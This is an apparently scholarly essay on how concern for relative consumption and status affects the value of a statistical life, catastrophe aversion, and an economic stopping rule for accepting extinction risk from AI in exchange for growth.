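Suppose comparison with others lowers someone's satisfaction score from 7.5 to 7. This takes away 20 percent of the value of being alive if the neutral point is 5, but only 8 percent if the neutral point is 1.3. The share lost therefore depends on the neutral point, and what people pay for safety is a better guide to that share than their satisfaction scores.

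### When one person dies and the others go on comparing

The VSL comes from choices about individual deaths, which leave other people alive. Each death may make those people better or worse off by comparison. If this effect were large, the loss from one death would be a poor guide to the loss per person in an extinction, because nobody would be left to make comparisons.

Suppose N people have an average consumption of C, and person i, who consumes c_i, dies. The average among the survivors becomes C − (c_i − C)/(N − 1). For each survivor, a fall of one dollar in the average is worth αU_c. There are N − 1 survivors, so together they gain

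αU_c(c_i − C).

When someone who consumed more than average dies, the survivors compare themselves with a lower average and feel richer, whereas they feel poorer if the person consumed less than average. Take the people with 50, 100 and 150 again, with α = 1/3 and U_c = 1.

| Who dies | Average among the survivors | Total effect on the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Person with 50 | 125 | −16.7 |
| Person with 100 | 100 | 0 |
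| Person with 150 | 75 | +16.7 |

The effects sum to zero, so if each of the three is equally likely to die, the expected effect on the others' status is zero. Extinction has no effect on survivors' status either, because no one survives. As far as comparison is concerned, then, the loss from extinction is the sum of what the victims lose, and going from one death to billions requires no correction for survivors' feelings.

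This doesn't depend on people comparing themselves with the average. Suppose they compare only upward, so that each person minds the average gap between them and the others, counting a gap of zero for anyone who has less. With the same α, the other two gain 16.7 in total if the person with 150 dies, and the survivors lose 8.3 in total if either of the others dies instead. The effects of the three possible deaths again sum to zero, because a random death leaves the survivors, on average, with the same mix of people to compare themselves with.

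The effects of particular deaths are also small. For someone who consumes twice the average, the survivors' gain with α = 1/3 is a third of a year's average consumption for each year of life lost. If that person values a year at six times their own consumption, or 12 times the average, the survivors' gain is about 3 percent of the loss. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the calculation assumes that the dead person's consumption disappears. Often heirs inherit the money, and the neighbors then compare themselves with the heirs.

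Many people would also object to counting satisfaction at a rich neighbor's death as a benefit. The objection makes no difference for extinction, because the satisfactions and disappointments cancel out anyway.

### Dying alone or together

Jones notes that in his model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. He adds that many people feel the two are not equally bad, which could justify more caution about extinction. Relative consumption gives no reason to treat them differently, because if a random tenth of the population dies, the average consumption that survivors compare their own with stays the same, apart from chance.

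There may be other reasons, and researchers in a small field have looked for them. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call people catastrophe averse if they prefer the number of deaths to vary less, given the same expected number, and catastrophe accepting if they prefer it to vary more.

*Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) gives the example of four passengers on a sinking boat whose only lifeboat holds two. The skipper can draw lots, in which case exactly two people die, or let all four get in, with a 50 percent chance that the lifeboat sinks and everyone dies. Under both plans, each passenger has an even chance of survival and the expected number of deaths is two. Someone who is catastrophe averse would draw lots, while someone who thinks people should share the same fate would let everybody in.

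Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that wanting to spread risk fairly conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophes. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, there will be exactly one death. Giving each of them an independent 50 percent risk is fairer, but it creates a 25 percent chance that both die.

Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, gave 118 people a similar choice. Either one unidentified person out of 100 would certainly die, or each of the 100 would face an independent 1 percent risk of dying. The certain death was preferred by 100 of the 118 respondents, which suggests catastrophe aversion. But in a later replication, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

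Most other studies had results similar to the replication's. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse.

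There are good reasons not to apply these results to extinction, though taken at face value they would make it less bad than the same number of separate deaths. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the answers were sensitive to wording. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78 percent chose a gamble over a certain outcome when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 72 percent chose the certain outcome when the same options were described in terms of lives saved.

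Some of the motives behind the answers also have little to do with the size of a disaster. In one study, 52 of 53 people chose to give 100 islanders an equal, weak dose of a scarce serum rather than a strong dose to half of them. Their choices matched their views on fairness almost perfectly. Respondents in another study blamed officials for many small accidents but attributed a rare large one to bad luck. And people may find it hard to feel that 1,000 deaths are ten times as bad as 100.

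The wish to spare people grief is one motive that could apply to extinction. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly when one of the four available aircraft is defective. Each member has the same chance of survival however the family splits up, but if they fly together, it is almost impossible for some of them to survive and mourn the others. Extinction would likewise leave nobody bereaved. A VSL that includes what people pay to spare their families grief would therefore be somewhat too high for extinction.

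People may also care whether they die alone or with others. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, studied rules for ranking risks to a population. Under one condition they identified, the ranking depends only on each person's chance of dying and the probability of each possible number of deaths. Gajdos and colleagues object that such a ranking ignores how many others a person dies with. They give the example of soldiers on patrol, who may find death easier to face in a group even if going out separately would be no more dangerous. They propose a weaker condition that lets a society take this into account, without claiming that every society should.

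But extinction also ends everything that normally continues after a person's death. *The Paradox of Doom* models this with family lines. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish their own death from human extinction, but someone who cares about their descendants does, because children can live on after a parent dies but not after extinction. If a family's births balance its deaths and it values each generation equally, ordinary mortality gives it no reason to discount the future, while the risk of extinction counts in full.

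The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a similar view by considering the size of the loss. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population when he wrote, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. They also report that Richard Posner, an American judge, used a VSL of $28 million when estimating the cost of extinction, to reflect its horror. Posner chose that number using his own judgment, and nobody has measured how much more than the usual VSL people would pay to avoid extinction.

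Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by the VSL, so it gives no weight to whether people die together. Anyone who thinks this matters can multiply the life-year ratio by a factor of their choosing. If extinction is twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the hazard above which it is best to forgo AI altogether in Jones's simpler model falls from 1.7 to 0.8 percent a year. The factor reflects a judgment about extinction, so it would apply equally to people who never compare their consumption with anyone's.

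## Do status concerns make the measured value of a life too low?

Jones's life-year ratio of 6 comes from people who pay for safety individually, while those around them keep spending as before. Frank and Sunstein (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, argued that such payments understate how much safety is worth when everyone pays for it together. American regulatory agencies at the time valued a statistical life at between $1.5 million and $5.8 million, and Frank and Sunstein wanted them to replace a typical figure of $4 million with one between $4.7 million and $7 million. Their reasoning also applies to slowing down AI, because everyone would give up growth together.

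### Two workers and a risky job

In Frank and Sunstein's example, Smith and his neighbor each choose between a safe job that pays $300 a week and a risky job that pays $350. Each values safety at $100 a week. Each also values earning more than the other at $100 a week, while earning less is as bad as losing $100 and earning the same has no effect. The table shows what each combination of jobs is worth to Smith, in dollars a week.

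| | Neighbor takes the safe job | Neighbor takes the risky job |
|---|---|---|
| Smith takes the safe job | 300 + 100 = 400 | 300 + 100 − 100 = 300 |
| Smith takes the risky job | 350 + 100 = 450 | 350 |

Smith does better in the risky job whatever his neighbor does, since 450 is more than 400 and 350 is more than 300. The neighbor faces the same choice, so both take the risky job and end up with 350 each. If both had taken the safe job, they would have had 400 each.

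Safety is worth $100 a week to each man, but an economist who saw only their choices would conclude that it is worth less than $50, because both turned it down at that price. Each man took the risky job partly to get ahead of the other, or at least not to fall behind, but neither got ahead because both took it.

The dilemma arises only if the men care enough about earning more or less than their neighbor. If that were worth $30 a week to them instead of $100, both would take the safe job. The economist could still underestimate the value of safety, because they would switch to the risky job once it paid an extra $70, although safety is worth $100 to them.

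### The size of the correction

In the example, a lead of one cent matters as much as a lead of $50, so the two men would take the risky job for any raise. The degree of positionality, α, lets the effect of a comparison depend on the size of the gap. Giving up a dollar lowers a person's utility by U_c if he pays alone, but by only (1 − α)U_c if everyone pays, which is why the social life-year ratio is the private ratio divided by 1 − α. With α = 0.4, a worker who would pay $1,000 alone would pay $1,667 if everyone else did too, because losing $1,667 when everyone does is no worse than losing $1,000 alone.

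This assumes that people don't compare their safety with other people's. Frank and Sunstein expected such comparisons to be weaker than comparisons of income, partly because it is hard to see how safe other people's jobs are. They also assumed that the people who benefit from a safety rule pay for it through lower wages. Some evidence supports this. When American states introduced workers' compensation in the early twentieth century, the earnings of nonunionized workers seem to have fallen by about a dollar for each dollar of benefits.

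### What the choices of families and chemists suggest about α

Frank and Sunstein cite a survey in which 56 percent of respondents preferred the lower income when offered a choice like earning $110,000 while others earn $200,000 or earning $100,000 while others earn $85,000. This preference doesn't require a strong concern for position, or a large α. If people care about the difference between their income and the average, anyone with an α above 0.09 would choose the $100,000. If they care about the ratio, the threshold is 0.11.

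Other surveys suggest an implausibly high α. When researchers ask Americans how much money a family needs to get by, the answers have risen over the decades about as fast as average income. This might mean that only relative income matters and α is 1. Dividing by 1 − α would then make the social value of safety infinite, and if a rule made everyone safer but equally poorer, the lost income would make nobody worse off. Frank and Sunstein reject this conclusion as extreme.

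The most cautious estimate they could find came from a Dutch study, which implied that a family needs a raise of about 3.3 percent to make up for a 10 percent rise in everyone else's income. For a family with an average income, this means an α of one-third.

Their other estimate uses pay instead of surveys. If workers like to outrank their colleagues, the most productive people in a firm should accept less than they produce, because they enjoy being at the top. The least productive should be paid more than they produce, to make up for being at the bottom. The gap between pay and productivity should be widest where colleagues work closely together.

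Frank had found this in earlier research on three occupations. For each extra dollar they brought in, real estate agents earned 70 cents more, car salespeople 24 cents more and research chemists less than 9 cents more. The most productive chemists in the sample brought in over $200,000 a year more than the least productive, but their salaries were only slightly higher.

To estimate α from these figures, Frank and Sunstein assume that real estate agents, who spend little time together, don't care how they rank among their colleagues, so the 30 cents missing from the agents' pay must have other causes. They round the chemists' pay up to 10 cents and add these 30 cents, which leaves 60 cents of the dollar as the price of rank. They conclude that a chemist would be as happy with a $4,000 raise for himself alone as with a $10,000 raise for himself and all his colleagues. This corresponds to an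 α of 0.6.

Frank and Sunstein consider two other possible reasons for the chemists' compressed pay. Employers might even out salaries to protect workers who turn out to be less productive than they hoped, or might be unable to tell who produces what. Frank and Sunstein argue that rival employers could lure the best chemists away, and that the grant money each chemist brings in is easy to measure. But a large grant may also bring its winner a better laboratory and a wider reputation. A chemist who values those might accept a modest salary without caring about outranking anyone.

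*Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a reply to the article, points out that the estimate implies a typical chemist would spend $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop colleagues from getting the same raise. The reply accepts that some people might do this but notes that others would pay to raise their colleagues' salaries, and it cites direct evidence that only a minority behave as Frank and Sunstein assume. The Costa Rican students' answers, which varied widely, are consistent with this.

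An average α can still give the right correction for a payment that everyone makes, although it hides who gains and who loses. Suppose half the population has an α of 0 and the other half an α of 0.8, for an average of 0.4, and each person would pay $6 alone for a little more safety. According to the formula, the safety is worth $10 each if everyone pays. People with an α of 0, who make no comparisons, would pay $10 for something worth $6 to them, a net loss of $4. For those with an α of 0.8, a shared payment of $10 hurts as much as losing $2 alone, so they would gain $4. The gains and losses balance at $10, but half the population would have good reason to vote against the payment.

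### How $4 million becomes $7 million

Most employees who give up pay for safety do so alongside their coworkers. A worker who moves to a safer firm with lower pay joins colleagues who have made the same trade, and so falls behind friends, relatives and neighbors who work elsewhere but not behind those colleagues. Frank and Sunstein give the example of someone whose reference group is half coworkers and half other people.

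Let h be the share of the reference group that pays along with the worker. Each dollar then costs the worker (1 − hα)U_c instead of U_c, so the payments that economists observe are already larger than those of someone who pays alone. To get from there to a payment by everybody, the observed value has to be multiplied by

(1 − hα)/(1 − α).

| α | h = 0 (the worker pays alone) | h = 1/2 | h = 1 (the whole reference group pays) |
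|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1 |

With h = 1/2, the formula gives factors of 1.25 for the Dutch estimate and 1.75 for the chemists. Frank and Sunstein use 1.17 and 1.75 to turn $4 million into a range of $4.7 million to $7 million. By their own logic, the lower factor should be 1.25, so their $4.7 million is too low.

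The error comes from mixing two kinds of dollar. In their example, a worker pays $1,000 for safety and falls behind the reference group by $500 on average. They reason that, for the chemists, losing $500 alone is as bad as losing $1,250 together with everyone else. They attribute $500 of that $1,250 to lost goods and $750 to lost position. They conclude that the worker could pay an extra $750 if nobody lost position, which gives the factor of 1.75.

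For the Dutch estimate, they take a third of $500 and say that the worker would pay an extra $167. But that figure values the lost position in dollars that one person gives up alone. When α is one-third, giving up a dollar hurts only two-thirds as much if everyone else gives one up too, so it takes $250 to match the loss. The factor is therefore 1.25, and the lower end of the range should be $5 million. The same error affects their estimate that someone who pays entirely alone would pay 33 percent more if everyone else paid too, which should be 50 percent.

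If h is one-half, the two estimates of α raise Jones's ratio of 6 to a social life-year ratio of 7.5 or 10.5. With α = 0.4, the ratio is 8 if half of the reference group pays and 10 if the worker pays alone. Nobody has measured h, and Frank and Sunstein chose one-half only for illustration. They accept that the usual estimates would need no correction if people compared themselves only with coworkers.

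Researchers could test the formula by comparing people's choices of jobs and cars. Someone who pays extra for a safer car usually does so alone, so h should be close to 0 for cars. If α is 0.4 and h is one-half for jobs, the same person should appear to value life 25 percent more when choosing a job than when choosing a car. This comparison would be difficult in practice because people also buy cars to impress each other.

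### Kniesner and Viscusi's objections

The best-known reply is Kniesner and Viscusi's *Why Relative Economic Position Does Not Matter* (2003). They argued that agencies should not adjust their VSL figures, because there is no reason to believe that relative position matters much to people's decisions or to the evaluation of regulations.

One argument is that researchers can't identify whom people compare themselves with. To estimate the effect of comparison, they have to choose a reference group, and if they choose the wrong one, the estimate may be wrong too. This is a good reason to doubt any precise value of α or h. It matters less for the other half of the calculation. If everyone gives up growth together, every possible reference group does too, so we don't need to know which one a person has in mind.

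Kniesner and Viscusi add that most statistical studies find the effects of reference groups to be small or impossible to pin down. Caplan (2025), in *People Barely Care About Relative Income*, rejects the idea that people mainly want to be richer than their neighbors, but Brady, Curran and Carpiano, in *Relative versus absolute income*, find that relative income predicts people's self-reported health and well-being far better than absolute income does. Their finding makes it hard to dismiss relative position altogether, but it doesn't give a value for α, because a good predictor of well-being may not be what people seek when they choose a better-paid job.

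Kniesner and Viscusi's practical objections are stronger, at least for regulation. Careful evaluations already include a high estimate of the benefits, which exceeds Frank and Sunstein's corrected value. Kniesner and Viscusi also calculate that almost doubling the VSL would barely change which regulations in a broad set are worth having. For example, an American court objected to spending $23.7 million to save a third of a statistical life. That is about $71 million per life, far too much whether a life is valued at $4 million or $7 million. Raising the value from $4 million to $7 million changes the verdict only on rules whose cost per life saved is between those two figures.

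This doesn't apply to AI. In Jones's stopping rule, any change in the life-year ratio moves the stopping point. Using a high estimate to allow for measurement error also doesn't address the claim that the central estimate is biased.

In the two-worker example, both men earn the same pay in either case, and both would prefer the safe job at $300 if they could agree on it. Neither wants a different distribution of income, although Kniesner and Viscusi describe the proposal as a way to add concerns about distribution to policy evaluation.

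### Does wage rank lower the value of a life?

In a later paper, *Value of a Statistical Life*, Kniesner and Viscusi (2005) looked in actual wage data for an effect of relative position. They matched data on workers' pay from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, with death rates they constructed from official statistics for groups of industries and occupations. They then estimated a standard wage equation, which predicts a worker's pay from the danger of the job and other characteristics.

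Next, Kniesner and Viscusi added a measure of relative position to the equation, either a worker's wage rank within their state or their rank among workers of the same gender in the state. This lowered the estimated VSL by 25 to 33 percent. They conclude that the effect is the opposite of what theorists of relative position had predicted.

Their reasoning seems to be that including rank in the equation holds it constant, as it would be if everyone paid for safety together. If fear of falling behind makes people pay too little for safety, the VSL should then rise. But the wage equation can't show what people would pay in that situation. In *Hedonic Wage Equilibrium*, Kniesner and Leeth (2009) explain that the relation between pay and danger results from sorting. Workers who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs, at firms where safety is expensive. The equation describes the bargains workers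 and firms make when each worker chooses separately. Frank and Sunstein's claim is about what the same workers would choose if everybody's pay changed at once, which never happens in these data.

There is also a purely statistical reason to expect the VSL to fall. If workers' ranks come from their actual wages, the rank variable largely restates the wage that the equation is supposed to explain. Suppose that nobody cares about rank and that workers earn an extra $1,000 a year for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which gives a VSL of $10 million. The extra $1,000 also moves a worker up the wage ranking. An equation that controls for rank compares workers whose pay is already similar, so it attributes part of the $1,000 to rank and only the rest to danger. The estimated VSL would then fall below $10 million even though nobody cares about rank.

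The result is also hard to interpret as an estimate of the correction. For 1/(1 − α) to equal 0.75 or 0.67, α would have to be −0.33 or −0.5. That would mean people are happier, on average, when others get richer, which conflicts with the survey experiments that put the average α between 0.2 and 0.6. Otherwise, this kind of model can produce such a number only if people mind being less safe than others more than they mind being poorer than others.

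A ranking of everyone in a state may also be too broad to capture the comparisons that matter to people. In the Finnish experiment, Xu and colleagues found that telling people their rank in a narrow group had strong effects, while telling them their rank in the whole country had weak and statistically insignificant ones. A statewide ranking falls somewhere between these two in breadth.

The 2005 paper is therefore weak evidence against the correction. A direct test would be to ask the same people, or randomly chosen halves of the same sample, how much they would pay for a little more safety if they paid alone and how much if everyone had to pay. Frank and Sunstein predict that the second amount will be larger.

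### What people think others will pay

If people don't care about relative consumption, the standard rule for a public good, such as clean air or a stable climate, is to provide more of it until the total that people would pay for a little more equals the cost of that increase. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *When the Joneses' consumption hurts*, showed that when people do care about relative consumption, the change needed in this rule depends critically on how researchers ask them what they would pay.

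Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2013) explain in *State-Variable Public Goods and Social Comparisons over Time* why the wording of the question matters. If researchers ask people what they would pay for a public good without mentioning that others will pay too, the answers are typically too low, and the government should provide more of the good than the standard rule suggests. If researchers instead describe a referendum in which everyone will have to pay, people can take into account that nobody will fall behind, so comparison with others gives no reason to adjust their answers upward.

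Suppose a program to reduce the risk of a deadly pandemic would cost $8,000 in a town of 1,000 people, all of whom have α = 0.4. If each person would pay $6 without thinking about what others pay, the total is $6,000 and the program looks too expensive. If each is told that everyone will pay, each would pay $10, for a total of $10,000, so the program is worth its cost. Dividing $6 by 1 − α gives the same $10. But someone who also applied this correction to the $10 referendum answers would get $16.67 per person and approve programs that residents don't want.

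Preventing extinction is a public good in the same sense, so whether the life-year ratio needs the correction depends on its source. A ratio taken from wages or purchases of safety equipment probably needs it, but one taken from a survey about a tax on everyone may not. A survey might need a partial correction if some respondents imagine paying alone and others assume everyone will pay.

According to the 2013 paper, the referendum format no longer simply restores the standard rule if people compare their consumption with what others consumed in the past. This is probably because lower consumption today also lowers the standard by which people judge their lives tomorrow, and some of those people are too young to take part in the referendum.

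Whether comparisons reduce support for public goods in practice is less clear. *Keeping Up at the Planet's Expense* (Akay and Kartal, 2026) uses a German survey that followed people from 2000 to 2020. People were less likely to report strong concern about the environment when their reference group's incomes were higher. This fits Frank and Sunstein's view that the effort to keep up with others crowds out shared goals. However, the study measures stated concern, and people who report less of it may still be willing to pay for a cleaner environment if their neighbors pay as well.

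### Should envy count?

Even if people would pay more for safety when everyone pays, one might object that they would do so out of envy, and that policy should ignore envy. Smith may dislike that his neighbor earns more, but the neighbor has done nothing to harm him. If governments gave weight to such feelings, they might also encourage them.

Frank and Sunstein leave open whether reducing envy can be a legitimate aim of policy. They argue that people have other reasons to care about relative position. Someone in a remote Indian village can manage well without a car, but a middle-class person in Los Angeles can't, however little they envy their neighbors. An old computer becomes a handicap once everyone else has a new one. Low pay may also lead others to think less of a person's abilities, which can harm even someone who feels no envy.

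They make a similar point about freedom. If one applicant wears an expensive suit to a job interview, the others may have to buy one too, and nobody gains an advantage. The applicants might all vote to ban suits that cost more than $300. It would be odd to forbid this agreement to protect their freedom, since they all chose it.

These examples show that much of α may have nothing to do with envy, but some of it probably does, and the two are hard to separate. We don't need to separate them if status utility adds up to zero. Suppose a planner refuses to count any of the satisfaction or pain Ben (α = 0.4, b = 10) gets from comparing himself with others.

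| | A year of being alive | Extra consumption, per unit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben pays alone | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Everyone pays, and the planner counts status | 6 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Everyone pays, and the planner ignores status | 6 | 0.6 | 10 |

The planner gets the same social ratio either way, because Ben's status stays at zero when everyone gives up the same amount.

The planner can't ignore envy and still use the private ratio of 6, because the prospect of falling behind has already lowered what Ben pays for safety on his own, which lowers the ratio too. A planner who thinks such feelings shouldn't influence policy needs to remove their effect from the measured payment by dividing it by 1 − α. So for someone who starts from a measured VSL, the objection from envy is a reason to make the correction.

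This also holds when only some people pay. Frank and Sunstein consider a safety rule that covers only dental workers, who would fall behind people in other jobs. With α = 0.4, a dental worker feels each dollar the rule costs them as a full dollar, but the people who compare themselves with that worker feel better off by 40 cents in total. A planner who counts status therefore puts the net cost at 60 cents. A planner who ignores status also arrives at 60 cents, because they leave out both the 40 cents that others gain and the 40 cents of the worker's loss that comes from falling behind. Frank and Sunstein still expect such a rule to be less popular with dental workers than one that applies to everybody.

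The planners may disagree if average status utility, k, isn't zero. The three people from the earlier example differ in b and k, but all have a private ratio of 6 and a social ratio of 10. A planner who ignores status would replace the 10 with b, the value of being alive without comparisons.

| b | Average status utility (k) | Social ratio if status counts | Social ratio if status is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
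| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 | −3 | 10 | 12 |

For the second person, the planner who ignores status gets the uncorrected ratio of 6, because the planner leaves out 40 percent of the value of an extra dollar to this person alone and 40 percent of what makes the person's life worth living. Someone who wants to keep using the private ratio could cite this case, but would have to believe both that people get this much of the value of being alive from their standing among others and that a decision about their survival should ignore that value.

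## How much does relative consumption change the extinction risk worth taking?

No published model seems to combine relative consumption with a choice between growth and extinction. The rule below comes from adding comparisons to Jones's simpler model, in which each year of AI use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Suppose that each person's utility is

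U = b + log c − α log C,

where c is the person's own consumption, C is the average, and b now includes every constant part of utility, average status utility among them. An extra dollar adds 1/c to the utility of someone who gets it alone. If everyone gets it, it adds (1 − α)/c for a person with average consumption, so α is the degree of positionality, as before.

### The stopping rule

Jones's rule values a year of growth at g · c · U_c, which is what it would be worth to one person whose consumption alone went up. When everyone's consumption goes up, a share α of that benefit never arrives. The expected loss from extinction is still δ · U, so another year of use is worth the risk as long as

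δ · U < (1 − α) · g · c · U_c.

Dividing both sides by δ · c · U_c gives

v(c) < (1 − α) · g/δ,

where v(c) is the private life-year ratio, the one that a person reveals by paying for safety alone. With α = 0 this is Jones's original rule.

Under logarithmic utility, the private ratio starts at 6 and equals 6 + (1 − α) log c after everyone's consumption grows by a factor of c. The table shows when this ratio reaches the stopping point if g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent.

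| α | Private ratio at which to stop | Years of use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 25 | 12 | 22% |
| 1/3 | 6.7 | 10 | 2.7 | 9.5% |
| 0.4 or more | 6 or less | 0 | 1 | 0% |

A modest α has a large effect because the starting ratio of 6 is already close to the stopping point. Without comparisons, the ratio has to rise from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years at 0.1 a year. With α = 0.2, it only has to rise to 8. This takes 25 years rather than 20 because shared growth adds less to utility, which slows the rise to 0.08 a year. With α = 0.4, the stopping point is 6, so the ratio is already there at the start.

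Within the range of 0.2 to 0.6 from survey experiments, the recommendation runs from 25 years of use to none at all.

Suppose a society with α = 1/3 followed the advice for people who make no comparisons and used the AI for 40 years. Survivors would have a utility of 8.67, but with a 67 percent chance of surviving, expected utility would be only 5.81, less than the 6 they would have if they had never used the AI. The best choice at this α is to stop after 10 years, which gives an expected utility of 6.03, only half a percent more than never starting.

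The threshold of 0.4 depends on the assumed growth and hazard. More generally, society should use the AI at all only if the hazard δ is below (1 − α)g/6, where g is the growth rate. With 10 percent growth, the highest acceptable hazard is 1.7 percent a year for α = 0, 1.1 percent for α = 1/3 and 0.7 percent for α = 0.6.

Below the threshold, the optimal risk in the model can still be enormous, even for people who care a lot about their position. If the hazard were 0.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, a society with α = 0.4 should use the AI for 100 years, with a 39 percent chance of extinction. Without comparisons, it should use the AI for 140 years, with a 50 percent chance of extinction. These figures depend heavily on logarithmic utility. After those 100 years, the survivors would consume 22,000 times as much as people do today.

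Comparisons reduce the value of shared consumption but not the value of living longer. Jones points out that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. If each year of AI use also made people's remaining lives 0.5 percent more valuable through better health, that would offset half of a 1 percent hazard, and a society with α = 0.4 would go from never using the AI to using it for 100 years. A large α is therefore a much better argument against risking extinction for higher incomes than against risking it for medical progress.

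### A formula that seems to raise the value of survival

Comparisons can also enter utility as a difference:

U = b + log(c − αC).

Johansson-Stenman and Sterner show that this formula and the earlier one, which depends on c/C^α, are special cases of a single utility function with a constant degree of positionality. The two formulas give the same answer in the stopping rule, though they seem to imply opposite effects of comparison on people.

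If α = 1/3 and today's average consumption is 1, then c − αC in the difference formula is 2/3, so an extra unit of consumption for one person adds 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 to that person's utility. If the private ratio is 6, being alive must be worth 6 × 1.5 = 9. When everyone's consumption grows by 10 percent, c − αC also grows by 10 percent, and utility rises by as much as it would if nobody made comparisons.

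| With α = 1/3, at today's consumption | Formula with c/C^α | Formula with c − αC |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of being alive | 6 | 9 |
| Expected loss from a 1 percent risk of extinction | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Gain from a year of shared growth at 10 percent | 0.067 | 0.1 |
| Gain ÷ expected loss | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The two formulas differ only in their unit of utility, like Ben's two scales in the earlier example, even though the first seems to lower the value of shared growth and the second seems to raise the value of survival. Every number in the last column except the ratio is 1.5 times the number beside it.

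The same is true at every later level of consumption. If everyone is equal, utility in the second formula is 6/(1 − α) + log c, and society should stop when utility reaches g/δ. Multiplying both sides by 1 − α gives the earlier rule. With α = 1/3, utility has to rise from 9 to 10, which again takes 10 years.

### Curvature above 1

When the curvature of utility, γ, is 2, the formula that corresponds to c/C^α is

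U = b − C^α/c.

A private ratio of 6 today requires b = 7, and the ratio after shared growth is 7c^(1−α) − 1. With α = 1/3, the ratio reaches the stopping point of 6.7 after 1.4 years, when consumption has risen by only 15 percent. The table compares the accepted chance of extinction for three values of γ, again with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard.

| α | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
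| 0 | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 1/3 | 9.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The AI is worth using only if 10(1 − α) is greater than today's private ratio, which is 6 for every value of γ. The threshold for α is therefore 0.4 in every column.

Choosing γ is complicated because economists estimate it mostly from choices that change one person's consumption while everyone else's stays the same. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner distinguish the curvature that governs such choices from the curvature that applies when everyone's consumption changes together. In one of their examples, which uses the difference formula with α = 0.5, the curvature is 2 when only one person's consumption changes but only 1 when everyone's does.

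A loss looks larger to someone when it also lowers their position relative to others. With α = 0.5, someone who alone loses 10 percent of their consumption loses 20 percent of c − αC, so they are wary of gambling with their own income. If everyone loses 10 percent, c − αC falls by only 10 percent.

Evidence from personal choices can therefore overstate how fast shared growth loses value. If γ is 2 for personal choices and the difference formula is correct, the accepted risk is 3.9 percent for α = 0.2 and 2.4 percent for α = 1/3, compared with 3.1 and 1.4 percent in the table. This offsets only part of the effect of α, and the threshold stays at 0.4.

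All of these results also assume that α stays the same as people get richer. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner call the evidence inconclusive but think it suggests that α rises with consumption. However, they also cite theoretical work in which the poor can be especially positional. If α does rise, society should stop using the AI earlier. Suppose α starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 each time consumption grows by a factor of 2.7. Under logarithmic utility, society should then use the AI for about 11 years instead of 25, and the accepted chance of extinction falls from 22 to 11 percent.

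### When growth and survival lose value equally

All the figures so far treat 6 as a private ratio. If 6 is instead the social ratio, the value of a year of life when everyone gives up consumption together, the rule becomes

social ratio < g/δ,

and α drops out. Under logarithmic utility, the answer is again 40 years of use and a 33 percent chance of extinction, however positional people are.

Here, status concerns devalue survival exactly as much as they devalue growth, as with Cleo in the earlier example.

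Equal devaluation requires the private ratio to be 1 − α times what it would be without comparisons. If the ratio without comparisons is 6 and α is 0.4, the choices of people who pay for safety when others don't should imply a ratio of 3.6. Those choices should also imply a VSL of about $6 million, with Jones's $10 million appearing only when everyone pays. If workers who pay alone already behave as if a life were worth $10 million, the condition fails.

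A modeler can also arrive at equal devaluation without any evidence about payments. One way to choose b is to decide the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. Under logarithmic utility, a ratio of 6 puts that level at about one four-hundredth of today's consumption, or $100 a year if the average is $40,000. But if people care about relative consumption, it matters whether everyone lives on $100 or only some people do.

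- If life would have no value when everyone consumed $100 a year, the social ratio today is 6. α cancels, and the answer is 40 years.
- If life would have no value for one person who consumed $100 while everyone else consumed $40,000, the private ratio today is 6. With α = 1/3, the answer is 10 years.

The distinction between these two kinds of poverty doesn't matter in models without comparisons. Anyone who adds comparisons has to choose one kind, and that choice alone can change the accepted risk from 33 to 9.5 percent.

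Comparisons with one's own past don't require a correction to the measured ratio if workers foresee how they will adapt. People get used to a higher standard of living, which also makes growth worth less than it first seems. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman include this habit in their model of public goods and find that it gives the government no additional reason to change how much of a public good it provides, because people already allow for it in their choices. Similarly, if half the pleasure of a permanent raise wears off, so does half the pain of a permanent pay cut. A worker who foresees this will give up more pay for safety, so the measured ratio already reflects habit. If workers don't foresee that they would get used to lower pay, they buy too little safety and the measured ratio is too low.

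### Who was paying when economists measured the ratio?

Most real payments fall somewhere between paying alone and paying with everyone. If a share h of a worker's reference group gives up the same pay for the same safety, the rule for the observed ratio is

observed ratio < [(1 − α)/(1 − hα)] · g/δ.

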